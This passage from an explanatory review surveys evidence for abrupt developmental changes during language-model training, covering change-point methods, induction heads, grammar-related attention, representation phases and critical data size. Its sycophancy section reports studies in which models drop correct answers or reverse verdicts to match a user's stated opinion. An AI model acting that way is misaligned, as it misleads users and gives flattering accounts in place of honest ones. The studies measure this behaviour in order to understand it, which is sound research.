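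Manna and colleagues suspect that the lasting errors begin at a stage when the model relies mostly on which word tends to follow which. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but in a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. Of the 24 categories the model got wrong, they set aside ten because the difference was too small or the sentences were poorly matched, and judged that 12 of the other 14 fit this explanation. They made these judgements by hand and had not yet tested them against an actual word-pair model.

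They also claim that the model's grammar takes shape in a critical phase that ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. This claim depends on when the changes happened, and their two methods give different times. For the nine categories that the model corrected, the average change point was step 20,367 by one method and step 6,994 by the other. For one type of question that the model kept getting wrong, the change points were steps 350 and 9,750.

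The first method, which they call CUSUM, subtracts the mean of all checkpoints before a candidate break from the mean of all those after it, and picks the break with the largest difference. Despite its name, it does not keep a running total. On a steady rise, the difference is the same at every candidate break (0.125 in the ramp above). Noise then determines which break is picked, and it has the most influence near the ends of the series, where one of the two means comes from only a few checkpoints. This may be why 15 of the 24 persistently wrong categories have their change point at step 350 or 1,250, near the start. The average change point for the group is step 5,542, but only one of the 24 lies between steps 2,300 and 13,000.

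The second method used the ruptures software library, which searches for breaks by minimizing an objective function, as PELT does. The breaks it found across all categories fall on just five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750. The search seems to have been limited to a coarse set of candidate checkpoints, so the similar averages for the three groups are weak evidence of a shared critical phase.

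Manna and colleagues made the first method their main one, partly because it separated the groups more clearly. Choosing a method by how well its results fit the expected pattern makes a false positive more likely. They also trained with only one seed. The finding that the model gets 24 categories wrong both early and late doesn't depend on either method, so it is more secure.

### When the measure creates the change

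*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) applied PELT to the Pythia models. Its order parameter, the ignition index, was based on a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available to the whole brain all at once. Rahbar looked for something similar in a language model by training a *probe* at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the model's internal activity. Rahbar then fitted an S-curve to the probes' accuracy from the first layer to the last. The index is the steepness of this curve.

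The 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model ran from step 0 to step 143,000. PELT, a changepoint detection algorithm, placed a break at step 256, where the mean index rose from 39.57 to 66.02. Rahbar loosely calls this a phase transition and notes that it comes well before induction heads form.

The rise depends on a single checkpoint, step 1,000, where the index is close to 300. Rahbar set 300 as the ceiling for fits that diverge, and calls the value at step 1,000 a likely artefact of fitting a curve to noisy data. Without this checkpoint, the mean after the break is about 40, the same as the mean before it. From step 4,000 onwards, the index mostly stays between 10 and 30, which is lower than in the first 128 steps, including step 0, when the model had learned nothing.

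The two means may also be impossible to tell apart. By the paper's formula, the S-curve goes from 10 to 90 percent of its rise over 4.39 divided by the index, which is 0.11 layers for an index of 39.57 and 0.07 layers for 66.02. The probes give only one accuracy per layer, so they can't measure widths this small. Both means show only that the accuracy jumps between two neighbouring layers.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model had no significant break, although its index reached 291 early in training and was near zero from step 4,000 onwards. Rahbar also ran a useful control on trained models by shuffling the labels that the probes learn from. The average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real structure in language. But the control doesn't show that a change in the index over training is reliable, particularly with only 200 sentences per task at each checkpoint.

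*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* has a different problem. This 2025 study trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, using five seeds and up to 600 passes over the text. At each checkpoint, the researchers generated a long sample and cut it into windows of 21 words. In each window, they counted the words that appear in Shakespeare ("correct") and those that don't ("incorrect").

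The main order parameter was the variance of these counts divided by their mean. This ratio is 1 for random events that occur independently at a constant rate, and less than 1 for more evenly spread events. For correct words, it began near 1 and ended well below it. For incorrect words, it did the opposite. The measures changed together at around 230 to 250 passes, while the loss curve stayed smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* interprets the swap as the model reorganizing how it forms words.

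But the swap follows from the fixed window size. Suppose each word is independently correct with probability p. The number of correct words in a window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. For incorrect words, it is p. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect words, without any change in how the words are arranged. The ratio therefore adds little to a count of correct words.

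Some of the study's other measurements don't have this problem. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked at about 250 passes and then fell sharply. Something probably did change quickly in this model. But the researchers located the change by eye, without a change-point test or a comparison with a smooth curve, and didn't test whether it sharpens in larger models.

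### Looking for changes without choosing a skill

All of these measures require the researcher to guess in advance what will change. The researcher can instead measure a general property of the model and look for changes in it, which might reveal developments that do not show up in a smooth loss curve.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which describes how much the parameters can vary without making the loss worse. The LLC is defined by the volume of the set of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ, and λ is the LLC.

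Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. Making the tolerance ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second parameter has no effect and the region is a strip. Making ε 100 times smaller then makes the strip 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. In simple sums like these, a parameter contributes 1/2 to λ if the loss depends on its square, 1/4 if the loss depends on its fourth power, and nothing if the parameter has no effect. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of parameters the model effectively uses, and a rising LLC suggests that the model is becoming more complex.

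Researchers can't compute this volume for a real model, so they estimate the LLC by sampling. Hoogland and colleagues did 20 runs of 200 small steps, all starting from the same checkpoint. Each step combined the usual training update with random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is the average loss over these steps minus the loss at the checkpoint, multiplied by a constant, which was about 21.7 in their language-model experiments. If the model has many unused directions, the random steps raise the loss only slightly and the estimate is low.

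A theory of idealized learning gives a reason to expect stages. In this theory, each region of the loss landscape has a score of about nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the LLC, and learning favors the region with the lowest score. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. The simpler solution has the lower score until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, and then the more accurate one does. Actual training doesn't follow this rule exactly. Hoogland and colleagues use it as an analogy and treat plateaus in the LLC as the boundaries between stages.

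They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training time, and marked the points where the slope was close to zero. This gave five stages, and they then looked for changes in the model during each one:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
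| 900–6,500 | It began to use word position and learned common three- and four-token sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads increasingly focused on the previous token, while the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

Some of the stage boundaries closely match changes in the model's behavior. Removing the model's information about word position made almost no difference to its loss before the first boundary, but raised the loss afterwards. The first four stages appeared with all five seeds. Late training was less consistent, and in three of the five runs the last stage split further.

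This is better evidence than a break in a single score, because measurements of the model's behaviour and its attention heads changed along with the LLC. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for those changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and a long enough search will usually find something that changes in any stage. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of time axis, and how close to zero the slope must be to count as flat. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model is rarely at one during training. The estimates were stable anyway, and it is unclear why. A boundary also doesn't imply a jump, since a slow rise followed by a slow fall has a plateau between them.

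Computing time may be the largest obstacle. The estimates for this small model took about 200 hours on an A100, a high-end processor for machine learning. With fewer sampling runs, each additional model took about two hours on a Google TPU, another specialized chip. Computing time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so applying the method to every checkpoint of a large model would require a lot of computation.

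The LLC can date a change without identifying which text the change is about. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, address this by measuring how the losses on two examples vary together when the model's weights vary slightly. Suppose the model is between two solutions, with probability q of being in the first and 1 − q of being in the second. The covariance between the two losses then includes the term

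q(1 − q) × (change in loss on example 1) × (change in loss on example 2)

where each change is the difference between the two solutions. If the losses differ by 0.4 and 0.5 nats, the term is 0.05 when q is one half, but only 0.018 when q is 0.9. It therefore peaks in the middle of the transition, and it is largest for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. A researcher could look for these peaks without knowing in advance which skill is about to appear.

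Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" during the first stage and hurts it during the second, and the measured influence peaks when the network starts learning a new distinction. Removing an example only while its influence peaked did more damage than removing it at other times, which is good evidence that the peaks reflect what the network is learning. They also report sudden changes in language models, for tokens such as delimiters, that line up with stages that were already known, so this result tests the method but is not yet a new discovery.

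### Ruling out other explanations

A break may have an uninteresting cause even if it fits the data better than a smooth trend does. The simplest cause to deal with is sparse checkpoints, which can make a steep climb look like a jump. If a developer saved the full state of the training run, including the optimizer and the position in the data, they can restart from the last checkpoint before the break and save more often. A steep climb will then spread over several checkpoints instead of staying between two neighbouring ones, as a real jump would.

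Averages can hide differences between test items. One of the BLiMP categories that Manna and colleagues counted as persistently wrong contains questions about both singular and plural nouns. The model did badly on the plural ones, where adjacent words make the ungrammatical sentence look natural, and very well on the singular ones, so the category's curve describes neither group. Total perplexity can also mislead because it is an exponential, and a few very improbable sentences can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Plotting each sentence pair separately, or using the median, would show whether many pairs changed together.

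The learning rate should appear on the same graph as the measure. Manna and colleagues list a warmup of 32,000 steps, longer than the whole series they analysed. If that setting is correct, the learning rate was still rising at every checkpoint and had reached only about 19 percent of its peak by step 6,000, around the end of their proposed critical phase. They report that the sizes of the attention weights began to differ between layers at about steps 4,000 to 6,000, and consider this a sign of specialization, but larger updates from a rising learning rate could contribute to the same pattern. Training again with a shorter warmup would help separate the two explanations. If the change shifted when the warmup was shortened, the amount of text could not be the only cause.

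Researchers can measure how often their procedure finds a break where none exists. They fit a smooth curve to the observed series, add random noise of the size seen between repeated runs to create a thousand artificial series, and apply the same change-point search to each. If the search finds a break as large as the observed one in 200 of them, the observed break is not convincing. The simulation has to include every choice the researchers made. If they tried two methods and kept the one with the clearer result, they need to do the same for each artificial series.

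## Changes found during pretraining

The best-documented changes in pretraining happen within the first ten billion tokens. For OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on about 4 trillion tokens, that is 0.25% of the run. During this period, models go from tracking word frequencies to using context, and several internal mechanisms form, some of them abruptly. Tendencies that matter for safety, such as giving in to a user who disagrees, change at less regular times, some only trillions of tokens later.

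### From single words to longer sequences

An *n-gram model* predicts words using counts of word sequences in a corpus. A unigram model ignores the context and gives each word a probability equal to its share of the corpus. A bigram model uses the previous word, so it favours "butter" after "peanut". A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. A neural language model's predictions can resemble those of an n-gram model, though it doesn't store a table of counts.

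Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely language models' predictions resemble those of n-gram models at 1,418 checkpoints. The checkpoints came from public Pythia and GPT-2 models and from 18 models that they trained themselves. These 18 were six seeds each of a transformer, which uses attention, and of Mamba and RWKV, which instead carry forward a running summary of the text. At each checkpoint, they correlated the model's log-probabilities for about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences with those from n-gram models.

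In every model, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on to longer sequences. As the models moved towards longer sequences, they moved away from shorter ones, and larger models moved further. A preference for words close in meaning to their context appeared after 10 to 100 steps, which is 5 to 52 million tokens for the 18 new models and 21 to 210 million for Pythia, whose batches are four times as large.

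These changes are crossovers, because the peaks are broad and overlap. The model's design matters little. From step 80 (about 42 million tokens) onwards, the predictions of the transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher.

Michaelov and colleagues also report that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning explain up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' word probabilities. The three measures overlap, and the correlation doesn't show how the models produce their predictions. The remaining few percent could also reflect most of the abilities people care about, such as arithmetic and recall of rare facts, since few words in ordinary text require them.

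### Induction heads

A model that has learned n-grams still can't use a pattern that occurs only in the text in front of it. Suppose that the text is "red seven lamp red". No corpus makes "seven" a likely continuation, but "seven" followed "red" last time. An induction head makes this prediction in three steps:

1. At the position of "seven", an attention head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The model's representation of "seven" now includes the fact that "red" came before it.
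2. At the second "red", a head in a later layer searches for a position with "red" recorded as the previous token, and finds "seven".
3. That later head copies "seven" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones, and it needs at least two layers. Strictly, the induction head is the later of the two heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured *in-context learning*, the ability to predict better as more of a text becomes available, by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th has a score of −0.4. Every model with more than one layer gained most of this ability in a brief window early in training. Induction heads formed in the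 same window, and the training loss had a visible bump.

The change is abrupt, and the scoring rule can't be the reason, because the score is the difference between two continuous losses. Olsson's group loosely call it a "phase change".

Olsson and colleagues' larger claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning. When they altered the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of the gain in in-context learning changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, however, the evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues rate it as medium.

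Later work suggests that the timing depends on the training setup. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads form later when the context is longer, and that batch size also affects when they form. The single change may also be specific to copying. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), small transformers trained to infer a task from examples before answering a query acquired the skill in several phases, each with its own circuit.

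Something similar may happen in real language models over a much longer period. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B, using prompts in which some labels recurred and others occurred only once. Both models copied a recurring label at their first checkpoints, after 21 and 42 billion tokens. The smaller model took far longer to learn when not to give a label. It gave one on 60 to 73 percent of the prompts with unique labels at its first three checkpoints, but on only 3 to 17 percent at its last three.

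With thirty prompts per condition, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of about 9 points, so the drop is much larger than the noise. But the drop happened between the checkpoints at 315 and 839 billion tokens, and a slow decline over that interval would produce the same scores. A harder skill, using an item's class to find the right label, appeared in the 7B model by 630 billion tokens but never in the 1B model.

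### Attention to grammar

A second abrupt change concerns syntax. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, with three random seeds and examined checkpoints up to step 300,000. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link from an adjective to its noun. To measure this, they picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often its strongest attention went to the grammatically linked word.

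This accuracy spiked early in the run and then levelled off. The loss kept falling steeply for a while, and the model's scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, began to climb only after the spike. The whole drop in loss took place between steps 20,000 and 30,000, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens at 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step.

To date each break, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t with the largest value of

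[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If attention accuracy is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.35 at steps 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000, the value at step 20,000 is 0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21. Like CUSUM, the formula can date a break but can't establish one. The other evidence is better. The break appeared at a consistent time in all three runs, and it survived continuous scoring and different horizontal axes. The learning-rate warmup had also ended at step 10,000, well before it.

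They also intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically linked words:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between linked words)

With a positive λ throughout, the specialized heads didn't form and the later gain in grammar didn't arrive. With a negative λ, which rewards such attention, the model improved sooner but ended up worse. A brief penalty, removed at step 3,000, gave a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Removing it at about step 6,000 worked worst, apparently because the model was then learning some other useful strategy.

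These experiments suggest that the structure is necessary for grammar in this model, and they show that it competes with something else. The timing alone could not show either. One weakness is that the penalty may interfere with any skill that relies on attention between related words, not only grammar.

### Phases in the representations and weights

Researchers have also looked for stages in the model as a whole. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, gave checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models 15,000 passages each and took the vector that the final layer produces at the last token of each passage. They then asked how many directions these vectors spread out in. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, their main measure is

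RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

When two directions each have half of the variance, RankMe is 2. When one has 90 percent and the other has 10 percent, RankMe is about 1.4. Another measure, αReQ, describes how fast the variance declines from one direction to the next. If αReQ is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if αReQ is 2, it has a hundredth.

RankMe falls while the learning rate warms up. It then grows by a factor of two to three in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and falls again in a "compression-seeking" phase. The sequence appeared in both families and across model sizes, while the loss mostly went down. The boundaries between the phases are turning points on a continuous curve.

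The phases coincide with changes in the models' behaviour. In Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, agreement with n-gram statistics peaked near the end of the expansion, which is consistent with the account from Michaelov and colleagues. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, then rose steeply, mostly during the compression. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved steadily through both phases. The rise on TriviaQA may be steep because factual questions need information from further back in the text, as Li's group suggest, but right-or-wrong scoring may also contribute.

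Li's group found a possible cause in a toy model. They trained a linear model to sort inputs into classes, and all three phases appeared when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and vocabularies have more entries than the models have internal dimensions. If this explanation is right, the phases result from the training objective and the statistics of the data, and can occur without a new ability triggering them.

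*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the widest check on repeatability. It covers fifty Pythia runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. Benchmark scores and probe scores for grammar, names and sentiment started to move away from their baselines around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The probe scores approached their final values around step 10,000, or 21 billion tokens. The runs were very consistent, apart from two unusual seeds at the largest size.

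Van der Wal and colleagues divide training into an initial phase, from step 1,000 to 10,000, and a "critical" phase, from step 10,000 to 100,000, when they say most improvement happens. Their results fit this division poorly. Probe results had nearly levelled off by the start of the critical phase, and benchmark accuracy declined during that phase for every model size except the largest.

They also fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states, here using statistics of the weights such as their overall size and spread. With five states, it placed the first transition at between 2,000 and 18,000 steps on average, depending on model size, and the three later ones 27,000 to 43,000 steps apart at every size. A five-state model would also produce such regular spacing if the weights drifted steadily, much as PELT cuts a ramp into flat pieces. The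 agreement between seeds therefore shows that the runs drift alike, but does not show that they share regimes.

Between training steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn grammatical gender, they suddenly developed a strong bias towards male words over female ones. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that bias benchmarks of this kind are unreliable, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its timing.

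### When models start to give in

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to accommodate a user's opinion or objection when the user has offered no new evidence. Researchers have usually attributed it to *post-training*, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training typically begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on example conversations, followed by *preference training*, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Preference training seems the most likely cause of sycophancy because people like agreement.

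Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 training histories. Each trial opens with a short moral story, such as one about a narrator who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then gives an opinion, makes a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", or says something neutral, and the model gives a second verdict. Each of the 240 stories ran with both first verdicts.

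Their main measure is *capitulation*:

capitulation = chance of reversing after an opposing opinion − chance of reversing after the neutral remark

The subtraction is important because models often change their verdict without any pressure. *Deference* measures how far the second verdict follows the user's side, regardless of the first verdict. It is half the difference in the probability of "wrong" between the user taking one side and taking the other, so its maximum is 0.5.

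The timing varies between models. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first available checkpoint, and neither behavior showed a lasting trend over 53 checkpoints. In Apertus 8B, levels of both stayed fairly low throughout 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, even though the data included instruction-style text. Capitulation rose only with supervised fine-tuning, from 0.10 to 0.27.

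After a first stage of several trillion tokens, OLMo-3 7B's developers moved to *mid-training*, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, more selective mix of text, which in this case included instructions. Within 2,000 steps, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 and deference from 0.21 to 0.43. Capitulation to bare challenges rose over the next 2,000 steps.

The new data may have taught the model to please people, but that explains only part of the jump. At the end of the first stage, the model reversed itself 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark and about 70 percent of the time after an opposing opinion. By step 2,000 of mid-training, the figures were about 32 and 91 percent. The gap between them grew by 35 points, 21 because the model reversed itself more often after opposing opinions and 14 because it did so less often after neutral remarks.

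Deference also stayed at about 0.33 when the user gave the opinion in a single message, with no earlier verdict from the assistant, so OLMo-3 was already following opinions. Its handling of longer exchanges changed, and it may mostly have learned how conversations work. The jump also depends on a plain layout with "User" and "Assistant" labels, because early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the usual chat format.

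Simpler forms of suggestibility appear much earlier. Huang and Cai cite a study in which OLMo-2 models began following a suggested answer within a few billion tokens. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) asked OLMo about its own mental states under five framings. Before training, the rate of denial differed by 0.4 percentage points between framings. From the first billion tokens onwards, the gap was between 32 and 50 points, and after 4 trillion it was still 43. At this stage a model is probably just continuing the text as the prompt suggests, which is what pretraining rewards. Whether that counts as sycophancy depends partly on the definition.

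### What post-training adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared the stages of three open models on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question after the user objects. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with the user's stated views, so 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT scores personal advice for flattery, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's assumptions. All the scores are percentages:

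| Benchmark | Model | End of pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
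| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are mainly responsible, and the table mostly supports them. But their headline figure, that models after SFT already have at least 85 percent of their final score, understates the importance of the later stages. On the Perez benchmark, OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above it at the end, so later training added about a third of the final bias. Most of that came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

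After SFT, all three models scored lower on SycEval than at the end of pretraining, but higher on the other two sycophancy measures. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9 percent at the end of pretraining to 24.5 percent at the mid-training stage, then rose to 53.4 percent after SFT.

Yang and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, and scored samples of training text along it. SFT and preference examples had broadly similar scores, but there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This comparison may understate the effect of preference training, in which a model learns from the contrast between the answers in each pair. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones. Other language models that had been through preference training also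 wrote much of the SFT data.

Late training also changes *which* questions a model gives in on, an effect that averages don't show. Huang and Cai used the pattern of capitulation across the 240 stories in an earlier checkpoint to predict the pattern in the finished model. They scored how much this improved on a prediction from answers without pressure, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect prediction. Across 29 training histories, the median score for the checkpoint at the end of pretraining was 0.03. In six models that they studied closely, the checkpoint after preference training scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

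Two models with the same pretraining can therefore have different weak points. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of reversal from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes-3 8B, but only from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's assistant, which started from the same Llama-3.1 base.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Preference training often leaves the average amount of sycophancy roughly unchanged, but it largely determines where the sycophancy occurs. A developer who tests only the pretrained model may learn that it gives in easily, but not which questions the released product will give in on.

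### Which changes coincide

Steps are a poor unit for comparing these studies, because a step in Pythia covers 16 times as many tokens as a step in the BERT runs. In tokens, the order is roughly this:

| Change | Models | Tokens processed | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for words close in meaning to the context | Pythia, GPT-2, Mamba, RWKV | 5–210 million | Gradual |
| Sensitivity to how a prompt frames a question | OLMo | Under 1 billion | Early checkpoints too sparse to say |
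| Grammatical gender and a preference for male words | Pythia, up to 410 million parameters | 0.2–2 billion | Abrupt for the preference |
| Induction heads | Transformers with two or more layers | About 2.5 billion | Abrupt |
| Attention to grammar, then grammatical judgement | BERT | 2.6–3.9 billion | Abrupt |
| Grammar, names and sentiment readable by probes | Pythia, up to 410 million parameters | 2–21 billion | Gradual |
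| Withholding a label that occurs only once | OLMo-2 1B | 315–839 billion | Checkpoints too sparse to say |
| Capitulation to a stated opinion | OLMo-3 7B | Several trillion, at mid-training | Abrupt |
| Capitulation to a stated opinion | Apertus 8B | After 15 trillion, at SFT | Change of training stage |

Several changes cluster at 2 to 4 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues cite the 2022 work for the formation of induction heads at 2.5 billion tokens. They also cite a later study in which these heads and several other mechanisms formed in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, regardless of model size. They suggest that core functions emerge at a consistent stage of training.

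The cluster is suggestive, but the Pythia models share a batch size, a dataset and a learning-rate schedule. Their learning rate peaks when warmup ends, at around step 2,000 or 4 billion tokens, and their internal representations change fastest then. The larger updates could speed up many kinds of learning at once. The match with BERT may be a coincidence. BERT predicts only the 15 percent of tokens that are hidden, so it had made about 400 to 600 million predictions by the time its attention to grammar appeared, compared with 2.5 billion for a model that predicts every token. The proposed turning point for the word-pair errors that Manna and colleagues studied came at only about 0.2 billion tokens, in a different set-up.

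The order in which changes appear is more consistent than their timing. Every model that Michaelov and colleagues tested learned frequency before longer sequences. In BERT, the attention structure appears before grammatical ability, even when a penalty changes when that structure forms. Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient to find a similar order in their small model. Sycophancy has no fixed place in this order, since it can be present from the first available checkpoint or appear when the data changes, and it doesn't coincide with any of the known internal changes.

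### Why late changes are harder to find

The beginning of training is easier to study than the end of a long run, partly because it takes far less compute. By the 6ND formula, training one of the 160-million-parameter transformers in the 2025 n-gram study on its full 2.1 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²², or 12,000 times as many. Researchers can repeat the beginning of training with many seeds and designs, and can intervene in it as the BERT study did. For the end of a long run, they usually have one set of checkpoints that a developer chose to publish.

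Small models are also of little use for studying skills that appear late. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* included six checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, but the model performed at chance on the task at all six, so they couldn't be used to work out the order of events. Even a run that takes little compute may become unstable too early. Chen and colleagues planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, or 39 billion tokens, because training didn't stay numerically stable in every seed after that.

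Late changes probably also take more tokens. If a change lasts for one doubling of the token count, one that starts at 2 billion tokens takes another 2 billion, and one that starts at 2 trillion takes another 2 trillion. Over 2 trillion tokens, the learning rate may fall a long way and the developer may switch to a new mix of data. The jump in OLMo-3 was fast enough to see easily, but it is hard to explain because it coincided with such a switch.

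Some of the gaps would be easy to narrow. The withheld-label result rests on six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, whereas Huang and Cai tested 85 from the same model's training. There may also be more to find in the larger OLMo-2 models. In the 7B model, Li and colleagues saw signs of another expansion and compression late in pretraining, long after the phases they could connect with n-grams and factual recall.

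## Thresholds in the amount, repetition and mix of data

New text, repeated text and the learning rate all change together within a single training run, so researchers also train many models from scratch on datasets that differ in one respect, such as the number of examples or the share of one source. Most of these models are tiny, and some are trained without ordinary text, but the experiments can show what a threshold depends on.

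### Critical data size

A model that trains for a long time on a few examples can memorize all of them and still fail on new ones. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, define the *critical data size* as the smallest number of training examples with which a model's expected test accuracy reaches a chosen level. They propose three regimes:

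- Insufficient data: the model memorizes its training examples and doesn't generalize.
- Sufficient data, close to the critical size: the model memorizes first and generalizes much later, which is grokking.
- Surplus data: the model memorizes and generalizes at about the same time.

The clearest case is a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. When trained on 1,000 or 1,500 of the 12,769 possible sums, it got fewer than half of the test sums right. At the critical training-set size, it memorized its training sums within 500 steps but needed about 3,500 steps to get all the test sums right. With more data, it generalized after about 500 steps.

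Models trained on text don't normally grok, so Zhu and colleagues changed the training to make it happen. For two sets of customer reviews, IMDB (films) and Yelp (businesses), they multiplied all the initial weights by 10 and set the weight decay to 0.01. A model that starts this way fits its training reviews while its weights are still very large. The training loss is then close to zero, so the data hardly change the weights any more, and only weight decay keeps shrinking them. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction γ, the time they take to fall from size w₀ to a size w* at which the model generalizes is

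t ≈ ln(w₀/w*)/γ

With the experiment's optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001, γ is 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001 per step. Undoing the tenfold enlargement therefore takes about 2.3/0.00001 = 230,000 steps. Test accuracy on IMDB stayed at chance for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87 percent. Much of that delay probably comes from the altered settings rather than from the film reviews.

The threshold in the amount of data was also much less distinct for reviews than for sums. As the share of IMDB used for training grew, the final accuracy rose gradually from about 67 to 80 percent. On Yelp, a model trained on a tenth of the reviews did only about 5 percent worse than one trained on all of them. These are crossovers, so the critical data size depends on the accuracy that the researcher requires. The models also only sorted reviews into positive and negative, and none of them predicted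 the next token.

### Whether larger models need more data

Zhu and colleagues also varied model size on IMDB, from 2 to 6 layers and from a width of 16 to 256. (Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token.) Larger models needed a larger share of the reviews to reach 80 percent accuracy.

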